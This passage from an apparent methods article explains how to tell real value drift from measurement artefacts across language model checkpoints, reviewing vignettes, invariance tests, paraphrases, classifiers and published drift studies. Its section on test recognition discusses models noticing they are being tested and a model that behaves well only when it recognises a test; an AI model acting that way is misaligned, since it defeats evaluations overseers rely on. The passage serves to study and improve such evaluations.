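Survey researchers have a similar problem when respondents use answer categories in different ways. King, Murray, Salomon and Tandon introduced anchoring vignettes in 2004 to correct for this. Respondents rate themselves and also rate short descriptions of other people on the same scale. Since everyone rates the same descriptions, differences in those ratings suggest that respondents use the scale differently. In *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, King and Wand (2007) developed methods for choosing and analysing the vignettes.

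In a vignette version of the PVQ, respondents can rate how much a portrait is like someone else. Suppose Anna has had the same job and holiday destination for twenty years, Ben tries a new sport most summers after checking that it is safe, and Carla climbs cliffs without a rope. Both checkpoints rate how well the risk-taking portrait fits each person and the default assistant.

| Who the portrait is compared with | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint, if its use of the scale changed | New checkpoint, if only its self-rating changed |
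|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Ben | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Carla | 4.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| The default assistant | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Assistant's position between Ben (0%) and Carla (100%) | 20% | 20% | 50% |

The assistant's rating rises by 0.6 in both versions of the new checkpoint. In the first, all the vignette ratings also rise by 0.6, so the increase isn't evidence that stimulation became more important to the assistant. In the second, the vignette ratings stay the same, and the assistant's rating moves closer to Carla's.

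The online course notes *Anchoring Vignettes* describe the simplest scoring method, which uses only the rank of the self-rating among the vignette ratings. This method would miss the change here, because the assistant ranks between Ben and Carla in every column. An analyst who prefers ranks needs more vignettes, placed closer together.

The method depends on two assumptions. Vignette equivalence means all respondents understand the person described in a vignette as having the same level of the quantity being measured. Response consistency means respondents use the answer scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015) point out in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* that researchers had never formally checked many of the vignettes in use against these assumptions.

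An update can violate vignette equivalence by changing what the model counts as a risk. Suppose Dana left a secure job to start a company and Erik speeds on his motorcycle. The new checkpoint rates the portrait's fit to Dana 1.2 points higher than before and its fit to Erik the same. These ratings suggest that the model now applies "taking risks" more to business ventures. An analyst who saw only the average rise of 0.6 would instead conclude that the model's use of the scale had changed. A set of vignettes is therefore more useful if it covers each sense of a word that might have changed.

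Response consistency fails if the developer trained the new checkpoint to talk about itself differently. A model that has learned to avoid claiming preferences may give itself lower ratings but rate Anna, Ben and Carla as before. The vignettes would then make a change in self-description look like a change in values.

*Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency* describes a test of this assumption that Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues devised for people. Respondents in an internet panel described and rated their health, and in a later interview they rated vignettes that were in fact descriptions of their own health. If response consistency holds, the two sets of ratings should not differ systematically.

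The test is easy to adapt to personas because the analyst already has a description of each one. Each checkpoint answers the item as a persona, such as Carla, and also rates Carla on the same item from her description. If the two ratings agree under the old checkpoint but differ by half a point under the new one, response consistency has changed. The default assistant is harder to test because there is no agreed description of it to use as a vignette.

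### Rewording an item and asking what it means

Paraphrases show whether a change in ratings depends on particular words. An analyst could write ten versions of the risk-taking portrait, five with the word "risk" and five without it. If ratings rise by 0.6 on the first five and by 0.1 on the others, the model probably responds differently to the word. If they rise by about 0.6 on all ten, the word is probably not the cause, but the model could still be either more attracted to risk or more inclined to give high ratings.

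Rewording an item without changing its content is difficult. Song and colleagues rewrote the same portrait to describe people who "sign up for the cliff jump while the others watch from the shore". This version is about physical danger, so it could miss a change limited to business risks. Scores on the original and rewritten PVQ40 items correlated at only 0.72 on average, even though the same models answered both.

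A difference in level between two wordings doesn't matter if it is the same for both checkpoints. What matters is the change on each version v:

D_v = (new checkpoint's score on v) − (old checkpoint's score on v)

If rewording raises both checkpoints' scores by 0.4, D_v stays the same. If D_v differs clearly between versions of the item, the estimated effect of the update depends on the wording.

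An analyst can also ask the model what an item means. For example, the analyst could ask each checkpoint, in 200 separate conversations, for one thing the person in the portrait might do. Someone who doesn't know which checkpoint wrote which answer then sorts the answers by type of risk. If 20% of the old checkpoint's examples were about business and 80% about physical danger, but 60% of the new checkpoint's were about business and 40% about physical danger, that would suggest the two checkpoints read the item differently.

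This is weak evidence on its own, because the explanation a model gives on request may have little to do with how it produces a rating. A stronger test specifies the meaning in the item. Suppose both checkpoints give an average rating of 4.4 to a portrait of someone who takes risks "such as starting a company" and 2.9 to one of someone who takes risks "such as driving fast". If the original item mixes these two meanings in the same proportions as the examples, its expected ratings are

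0.2 × 4.4 + 0.8 × 2.9 = 3.2 and 0.6 × 4.4 + 0.4 × 2.9 = 3.8

These match the observed ratings, although the ratings of the two specific versions did not change. The simplest explanation is that the model now reads the item differently but is as attracted to each kind of risk as before. Real data will rarely fit this well. But if the ratings of both specific versions had also risen by 0.6, the analyst could rule out a change in the mix of meanings as the main cause.

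### The Political Compass in three languages

Changing every item at once shows how much a total score depends on the version of the questionnaire. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) did this with the Political Compass, a set of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. They gave it to five models in English, Spanish and French, with each statement in a separate request and four runs per language. They also made paraphrased versions by machine-translating each language version into German and back.

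Average answers to the official and paraphrased items correlated at 0.79 to 0.97, depending on the model and language. GPT-3.5 had the three lowest correlations, and the other models' were all about 0.90 or higher. The scores still moved considerably. On the English version, four of the five models scored 0.9 to 2.5 units further right on the economic axis with the paraphrased items. A high correlation can hide such a shift, as with the displacement described earlier, so it doesn't show that the wording hardly matters. The two versions ran in separate sessions, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

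The study included three generations of OpenAI models, and the estimated change between them depends heavily on the language. The table gives their economic scores on the official versions, and lower scores are further left.

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 | −0.06 | −2.28 | −6.56 |

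Testing only in English would show no change between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, while testing only in French would show a large move to the left. An independent machine translation into French gives a change of about 7.3 units, so a poor official translation is not the main reason for the difference. GPT-3.5 may have handled French political statements less well than its successors, but the study was not designed to identify the cause.

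Levy Yeyati and colleagues did not fit a latent variable model, so their results do not test measurement invariance in the sense used here. They do suggest a useful check for updates, which is to compare responses to each item across several languages and wordings. A change that appears in several of them is unlikely to come from one oddly phrased item. When the versions of an item disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is right, so the report should give the result for each.

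### Fine-tuning a model by a known amount

The most direct way to learn how an instrument responds to a change in the model is to change the model deliberately. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this with questions about a model's behaviour instead of a rating scale. One set had 30 questions on self-interest, each in six paraphrases, such as whether the model would accept more resources or access than its task needs. Another language model classified the answers, and the score was the percentage classified as aligned.

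As in the earlier proposal to calibrate cut-offs on a single checkpoint, Kaplan first compared each model with itself, by having it answer all the questions twice. Across 40 configurations, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40, as expected by chance. These intervals treat the six paraphrases of a question as related, because treating them as independent would have understated the variance of some comparisons by a factor of up to three.

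Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions. Kaplan varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all, but kept the questions and the amount of training the same. The table shows the percentage-point change in the self-interest score relative to the version trained only on correct answers. Kaplan also trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, on fewer mixtures.

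| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | | | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At 75% harmful, the drop of 1.2 points with reasoning on is within the noise, but the same weights scored 30.4 points lower with reasoning off. Two later experiments with reasoning off gave smaller drops of 20.9 and 22.9 points, so the contrast is more certain than its size. A ceiling effect explains part of the contrast, because the model trained on correct answers already scored about 97% with reasoning on, but it can't explain most of a 30-point gap. Kaplan suggests that training on answers without reasoning mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning allows its original safety training to influence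 its answers again.

The reasoning setting affected the score even without fine-tuning. The original Qwen3.5-9B gave the aligned answer to 95.6% of the self-interest questions with reasoning on and 82.8% with it off. An update that changes the default from off to on can therefore raise the score by about 13 points without changing the weights. In one later experiment, only 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, reduced the drop at 75% harmful from 21 points to 5. An analyst should run both checkpoints with reasoning on and off, and compare scores from the same setting.

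In some answers, the model had also misread the question, for example by treating a question about its own conduct as one about the user's situation. The classifier still put these answers into one of its categories. Excluding them left the main results intact, but three marginal differences were no longer distinguishable from zero. Counting these misreadings for each checkpoint would be a simple way to check whether an update changed how often they occur.

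Researchers who can fine-tune the old checkpoint could use a similar design for a value questionnaire. They would train one copy on text that favours novelty without mentioning risk, and another on neutral text in which "risk" usually refers to business. If the first copy's ratings rise on all the stimulation items and the second copy's rise only on the risk-taking portrait, they can compare the actual update with both patterns. A match with one pattern would make that explanation more plausible but would not prove it, since other kinds of training could produce the same pattern.

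A third copy, trained on unrelated text, is needed as a control because fine-tuning can have side effects whatever its content. For example, training Qwen3.5-9B only on correct medical answers reduced its refusals of harmful requests by 31 points with reasoning off. Measurements inside the model need the same control. When 75% of the training data was harmful, an internal measure of power-seeking had moved 71% as far as it did at 100%, although the model's answers with reasoning on had barely changed. But training on correct answers alone had moved this measure about twice as far as the harmful content moved it beyond that. A shift in an internal measure is therefore not enough to show that a change in the model was harmful.

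Kaplan's results come from two small models, mostly with one training run per mixture. The experiments also calibrate the instrument only loosely, because the share of harmful answers in the training data is known but the model's degree of self-interest is not.

### Questionnaire scores and scores from generated replies

Song and colleagues studied a much larger change, from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. They compared four such pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families on three prosocial scores: benevolence and universalism from the PVQ40, and agreeableness from a Big Five inventory. Questionnaire scores rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though one rise was only 0.003 scale points. The average increase across all 12 was 0.88 points.

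They also measured how likely each model was to generate certain replies to real user questions. The dataset, Value Portrait, has 104 questions with five possible replies each. Its creators linked replies to values and traits by asking 681 people how similar each reply was to their own thinking. On this measure, the three prosocial scores rose in only seven of the 12 comparisons, and the average change was zero.

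Instruction tuning did affect the generation scores, but not in the same way as the questionnaire scores. Song and colleagues compared the pattern of changes across all ten values using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of changes are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. The changes in generation scores were similar across model pairs (average cosine 0.78). Within a pair, however, the changes in questionnaire scores did not match the changes in generation scores (average cosine −0.10).

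This result shows that a rise in a questionnaire score may not extend to the model's replies, but the generation measure also has weaknesses. It uses the probabilities of fixed replies instead of text the model writes freely. The models also didn't give similar scores to replies linked to the same value, so it is unclear whether the ten generation scores measure ten coherent values. When the two methods disagree about an update, an analyst can't assume that the generation scores are correct.

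### What a numeric self-report measures

Asking for a rating can also change the state it is supposed to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied this in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, over 100 conversations per model. They trained probes to estimate wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from a model's internal activations, then compared the probe scores with the models' own ratings from 0 to 9.

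Probe scores from just before the question predicted the ratings poorly. Among the model and state combinations with a clear positive relationship, they explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for scores at the start of the answer. The question shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much.

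Shifting the activations along a probe's direction changed the ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so the ratings depend on these directions. But the relationship between ratings and probes was not specific to the state in question, since a rating was more strongly related to its own probe than to each of the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. The later probe score comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so its closer relationship to the rating may partly reflect the number the model is about to give.

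Values may be less sensitive to a single question than these momentary states are. Still, an update could change how a model responds to rating questions in general without changing its ordinary replies. One way to check is to compare the model's ratings with its behaviour in conversations that contain no rating question.

### Recognition of the questionnaire or the test

A model that recognises a questionnaire may answer it differently from an ordinary question. Song and colleagues measured this recognition by showing models an item and the definition of a value and asking whether the item measures that value. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 when every answer is correct and falls with both missed and false matches. The average was 0.69 for the PVQ40 and 0.09 for Value Portrait. Giving both checkpoints this task would show whether the new one is better at identifying what the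 items measure, but not whether it uses that knowledge when rating them.

An invariance test can miss a change in how often the model recognises the questionnaire. Suppose the new checkpoint recognises the PVQ in 80% of conversations instead of 40%, and recognition raises ratings of the universalism items in proportion to their loadings because universalism is socially desirable. As explained earlier, the scalar test cannot distinguish the resulting shift in ratings from a rise in the factor mean.

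Items that conceal their purpose help detect this. Song and colleagues gave their four model pairs both the original PVQ40 and the rewritten version, then calculated how much of the variation in a model's item scores depended on the value each item measures. Instruction tuning raised this share from 42% to 61% on average for the original items, but it stayed at about 45% for the rewritten ones. Instruction tuning may therefore make answers more consistent mainly when an item's purpose is obvious. The evidence is limited because the p-value of 0.0625 is the lowest possible with four pairs. The analysis also compares items within one model, so it does not show how the loadings across personas would change.

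The same comparison works for two ordinary checkpoints. If the universalism score rises by 0.5 on the original items and by 0.1 on the rewritten ones, recognition of the original items is a plausible explanation for most of the increase. This pattern alone isn't conclusive, because the rewritten items may measure something slightly different.

Kaplan looked for signs that models identified his questions as a test. Two language models rated how likely the questions were to come from a test, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. But among the 30 self-interest questions, those that looked most like a test showed no more or less change after fine-tuning than the others.

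He also counted how often models mentioned being tested in their reasoning. The original Qwen3.5-9B and the versions trained on medical advice did so on 11 to 15% of questions, compared with 34% for a version trained on risky financial advice. An update can therefore change how often a model mentions being tested, even if its training data has nothing to do with tests. But more mentions did not always mean different answers. When the prompt contained 100 examples of harmful medical advice, the original model mentioned being tested on 75% of questions, but its self-interest score barely changed.

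Such counts are only a rough measure. Kaplan had to replace his first list of search terms because it matched cases where the model was merely "evaluating" its options. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and a model that deliberately behaves well whenever it recognises a test would defeat any set of recognisable questions. Kaplan suggests guarding against this with internal measurements and questions drawn unpredictably from real use, but he did not test whether either works.

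## What published comparisons of model generations can support

Readers of a report on value change usually can't run the checks described so far because they don't have the two checkpoints. They can still work out which level of invariance the report's claim needs and whether the researchers offer evidence for it.

As of October 2026, a literature search had found no published study that applied the full sequence of configural, metric and scalar invariance tests to a value questionnaire across successive versions of one model. Published comparisons therefore rest on weaker evidence. Developers have also replaced most of the models compared, so the findings are more useful as examples of method than as descriptions of current models.

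### Showing that scores changed

A claim that scores changed requires evidence that the change exceeds chance, but it doesn't require invariance. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) make such a claim about trustworthiness benchmarks in *The Moving Target*. They tested three successive generations of each of four lines of open chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). The average absolute change between neighbouring generations was well above what they would expect from independent answers without drift.

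Such a reference level is necessary because absolute changes do not average to zero. *The Moving Target* covers five benchmarks with three prompt templates each, for a total of 180 evaluations averaging 200 item-level decisions each. If a model gives the desired answer half the time, two independent runs of 200 items will differ by about 4 percentage points on average, even if the model has not changed. The result also held under stricter scoring and when the researchers left out one benchmark or one line of models at a time.

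This is good evidence that a benchmark score from one checkpoint should not be assumed to hold for the next. It does not show whether the models became more trustworthy, because absolute changes don't show whether scores rose or fell, and a new generation may also handle the prompts or the answer format differently.

### Averages and spread in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families

Zhang and colleagues report that successive releases in a model family have different value profiles, based on each model's answers in 625 situations. This is a comparison of averages, so interpreting the difference as a change in values requires scalar invariance.

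The second claim is that the profiles become more concentrated from one generation to the next, most clearly between GPT-2 and GPT-5. This claim compares variances, so it requires metric invariance. If the spread of a score halves, the situations may now change the model's values half as much, or its answers may now change half as much for the same change in values.

The second finding is doubtful even as a description. The study's dispersion figures are 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.116 for GPT-4o, 0.080 for GPT-4.1 and 0.150 for GPT-5, so the newest of the four varies most. Between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, dispersion barely fell, from 0.083 to 0.079. The trend in the GPT family may be largely due to starting with GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI did not train to follow instructions. If GPT-2 can't process a survey question reliably, its answers will scatter for reasons unrelated to values.

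Zhang and colleagues score every model with the same key, which counts some questions positively and others negatively towards a value. Mixing the two offers some protection against response bias. If a value has 20 positive and 10 negative questions on a common scale, a one-point rise in every rating raises its average score by only a third of a point. But a fixed key assumes that each question works the same way in GPT-2 and GPT-5, which is what an invariance test would check.

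The design would allow a partial test of invariance, in which an analyst treats the situations as paired respondents across GPT-4o and GPT-5 and fits a factor model to the questions for one value. The limited variety of the situations would still be a problem. The study's conclusion that any evaluation of values should state the model version does not depend on such a test, because it only requires that scores differ.

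### Moral values across editions and levels of capability

Naser (2026), in *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications*, followed moral values across released editions of 14 models. Concluding that those values drifted requires scalar invariance, and with only 14 models, the evidence for invariance would have to come from personas or contexts within each edition.

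Kaplan lists Naser's article among several studies of how deployed models change, and notes that none of them states the resolution of its measurement, meaning the smallest change it could have detected. Without that information, a reader can't distinguish a stable value from one that changed too little to detect. Chen, Zaharia and Zou come close to providing it in another of the listed studies. They tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and also repeated questions to an unchanged version, whose answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other.

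Kaplan's experiments show why claims of stability need such a figure. When a quarter of the training answers were harmful, Qwen3.5-9B's self-interest score with reasoning off fell by 4.7 points, with a 90% interval from −9.2 to +0.3. This is weak evidence of a change but not evidence of stability, because the data are compatible with a drop of nine points. Kaplan counted a result as "no change" only if the whole interval lay within 5 points of zero.

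Kirgis compares models by capability instead of generation. In his data on moral vignettes, more capable models differ more from one another and from a representative human sample. This pattern could also arise because weaker models answer more randomly, which would pull all their averages towards the middle of the scale.

Suppose a model would rate violations of one moral foundation 3.5 and violations of another 2.5 on the scale from 0 to 4, but picks a number at random 40% of the time. Random picks average 2, so the observed ratings are

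0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.9 and 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.3

Random answers shrink the gap from 1.0 to 0.6. A more capable model that made the same judgments but never answered at random would show the full gap and appear to have more distinctive moral views. In the factor model, random answering lowers the loadings, so the comparison needs metric as well as scalar invariance. Repeating each vignette several times would show how random each model's answers are.

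### Versions of Mistral Small and GPT-4o on Value Portrait

Song and colleagues used the Value Portrait dataset to score how likely models were to generate certain replies. The original study, *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), used the dataset as a questionnaire. It asked 44 models, including versions of Mistral Small and GPT-4o, to rate on the PVQ's six-point scale how similar each reply was to their own thoughts.

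Han and colleagues averaged each model's answers over six prompts, three of which listed the answer options in reverse order, and then centred the scores. A preference for the first option or a uniform shift towards high ratings should therefore have little effect on a comparison of two versions. Centred scores support only claims about relative priorities, and even those claims require the answers to reflect the model's values in the same way in both versions.

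The study's main evidence of validity comes from human participants. About 46 of them rated each reply, and a reply counts towards a value if these ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with the participants' own PVQ21 scores for that value. This links the replies to human values, but it does not show that a model's ratings of replies for the same value vary together, let alone that they do so equally in two versions of the model.

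Some of the links are probably due to chance. Of the 5,200 correlations between the 520 replies and ten values, 549 passed. With 46 participants, about 4% of correlations (roughly 220) would pass even if no reply were related to any value. If a reply is linked to a value only by chance, the score for that value partly reflects something unrelated to it. An update could then change the model's rating of that reply, and therefore the score, without affecting the value.

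| Study | What it compares | Invariance needed for a claim about values | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Trust benchmarks in three generations of four model lines | None for "scores changed", scalar for "trustworthiness changed" | A no-drift reference and three prompt templates |
| Zhang and colleagues | Value profiles in three model families | Scalar for averages, metric for spread | The same situations and scoring key for every model |
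| Naser | Moral values in released editions of 14 models | Scalar | Kaplan's summary mentions none |
| Kirgis | Moral judgments of 21 models with different capabilities | Metric and scalar | A human baseline |
| Han and colleagues | Relative value priorities of 44 models, including several versions of the same model | Scalar | Reversed option orders and validation in people |

### A worked case: did ChatGPT move to the right?

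*“Turning right”?* (2025) reports a rightward "value shift" across versions of ChatGPT, based on more than 3,000 runs of an adapted Political Compass. That many runs make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not show whether newer versions use the answer options the same way as older ones.

The Political Compass offers four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A model that scores on the left will move right, towards the centre, if it simply chooses the two strong options less often. The table shows how this could happen with 20 economic statements. It uses a simplified scoring in which a strong answer counts 2, a mild one counts 1, and the total is rescaled to run from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

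| | Strongly left | Left | Right | Strongly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −6.0 |
| New version, if strong answers became rarer | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0 | −4.5 |
| New version, if its positions changed | 12 | 1 | 7 | 0 | −4.5 |

Both new versions score 1.5 points further right. In the first, not one answer has changed sides. In the second, three statements have moved from left to right. A report that gives only the total score can't distinguish the two, but these additional data could:

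| Extra data | If strong answers became rarer | If positions moved to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers on the left, ignoring strength | Stays at 16 | Falls to 13 |
| Unpolitical statements with the same four options | Fewer strong answers | No change |
| A left-wing persona | Moves right | Moves right |
| A right-wing persona | Moves left | Moves right |

The test in the first row requires no new data if the researchers kept the individual answers. The test in the last row is the most informative because the two explanations predict movements in opposite directions. This test works only if a change in the default assistant's positions also shifts its personas, which may not happen with strongly worded personas.

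A metric test might miss the change in answering habits, because it cannot detect loadings that all shrink by the same factor.

Other evidence on OpenAI's models does not show a consistent move to the right. In the three-language study described earlier, the English economic scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were almost identical, while the Spanish and French scores moved left. *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), a working paper on the English and Spanish versions of the test, points out that research on ideological drift typically assumes that the language of the test makes no difference. The studies ran the test differently, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Given this much disagreement, the safest reading is that the newer versions scored further right on one adaptation of the test.

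### Reading stances from generated answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' values from written answers rather than a rating scale. They followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training, in which developers turn a base model into an assistant. At each saved checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. The researchers treated the average probabilities for each topic as the model's value on that topic.

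The main shifts came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the share of neutral responses on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When they used Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, the neutral share rose by only 1 point and support rose by 15.

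Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation, a later training stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers, rarely changes these values much. Their figures for a standard preference dataset are more mixed, with support on climate change rising by 1 point when the training method was DPO, 20 when it was PPO and 27 when it was SimPO.

This design avoids several of the problems with questionnaires. The model doesn't choose a number or say what is "like me", so a preference for high ratings cannot affect the result. The questions come from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for language models, so a model is less likely to recognise them as a psychological test. The study defines a value as the average stance on a topic, not as a factor behind several items, so there are no loadings to compare. But this design supports narrower claims, since more support for immigration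 does not establish that universalism has become more important.

The invariance question moves to the classifier. Let p be the true share of supportive answers, s the probability that the classifier labels a supportive answer correctly, and f the probability that it labels any other answer as supportive. The observed share is then

q = f + (s − f)p

This has the same form as the item equation, with f as the intercept and s − f as the loading. If both are the same at two checkpoints, the observed change is (s − f)Δp, which has the right direction but is somewhat too small.

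Suppose 30% of a model's answers express support at both checkpoints, and the classifier correctly identifies 92% of them. At the old checkpoint, it also mislabels 4% of the other answers as support, so the observed share is 30.4%. After the update, the model begins its answers by acknowledging the user's concerns, and the classifier mistakes this for support more often. If the false positive rate rises to 14%, apparent support rises by 7 points to 37.4%, although the model's stance has not changed.

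Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after a change, as long as those biases stay the same. Using the same classifier does not guarantee that they do, because it may make different errors on texts written in different styles, and post-training changes a model's writing style considerably.

*Value Drifts* reports that two of its researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from 85% to 96%. More importantly, an overall rate does not show whether s and f stayed the same from one checkpoint to the next. To check this, people who don't know which checkpoint wrote which answer would have to label a sample from each. About 180 answers they label unsupportive would be enough to estimate an f of around 0.08 with a standard error of 0.02.

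Part of the 38-point rise in "neutral" responses may reflect a greater tendency to avoid the question, as with refusals on a questionnaire. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that training on WildChat made models more neutral because its answers come from GPT-3.5, which tended to give refusal-style replies. The 256-token limit could have a similar effect, because it may cut off responses that start with a long overview before they take a position. Base models, tested at the start of training, also received a slightly different prompt, with the word "Response:" added after each question.

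### What a report should contain

A model's name alone does not identify a checkpoint, because providers can put a new version behind an existing name. In a study that Kaplan cites, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in the provider's interface. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests. A reader of such a result can't tell which versions the researchers compared.

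Before accepting a claimed value shift, a reader should look for these items in the report:

1. The exact checkpoints, test dates, prompts, languages and reasoning settings.
2. What counts as a respondent, how many there are, and whether both checkpoints answered as the same ones.
3. A comparison of the old checkpoint with itself, and the smallest change the study could have detected.
4. The fit of the factor model at each checkpoint and the results of the metric and scalar tests, with cut-offs set in advance.
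5. The items that changed, and the estimated shift with and without them.
6. Refusal rates for each checkpoint and a check for changes in answering habits, such as reverse-keyed items.
7. For generated answers, the classifier's error rates at each checkpoint.
8. The individual answers, so that others can repeat the tests.
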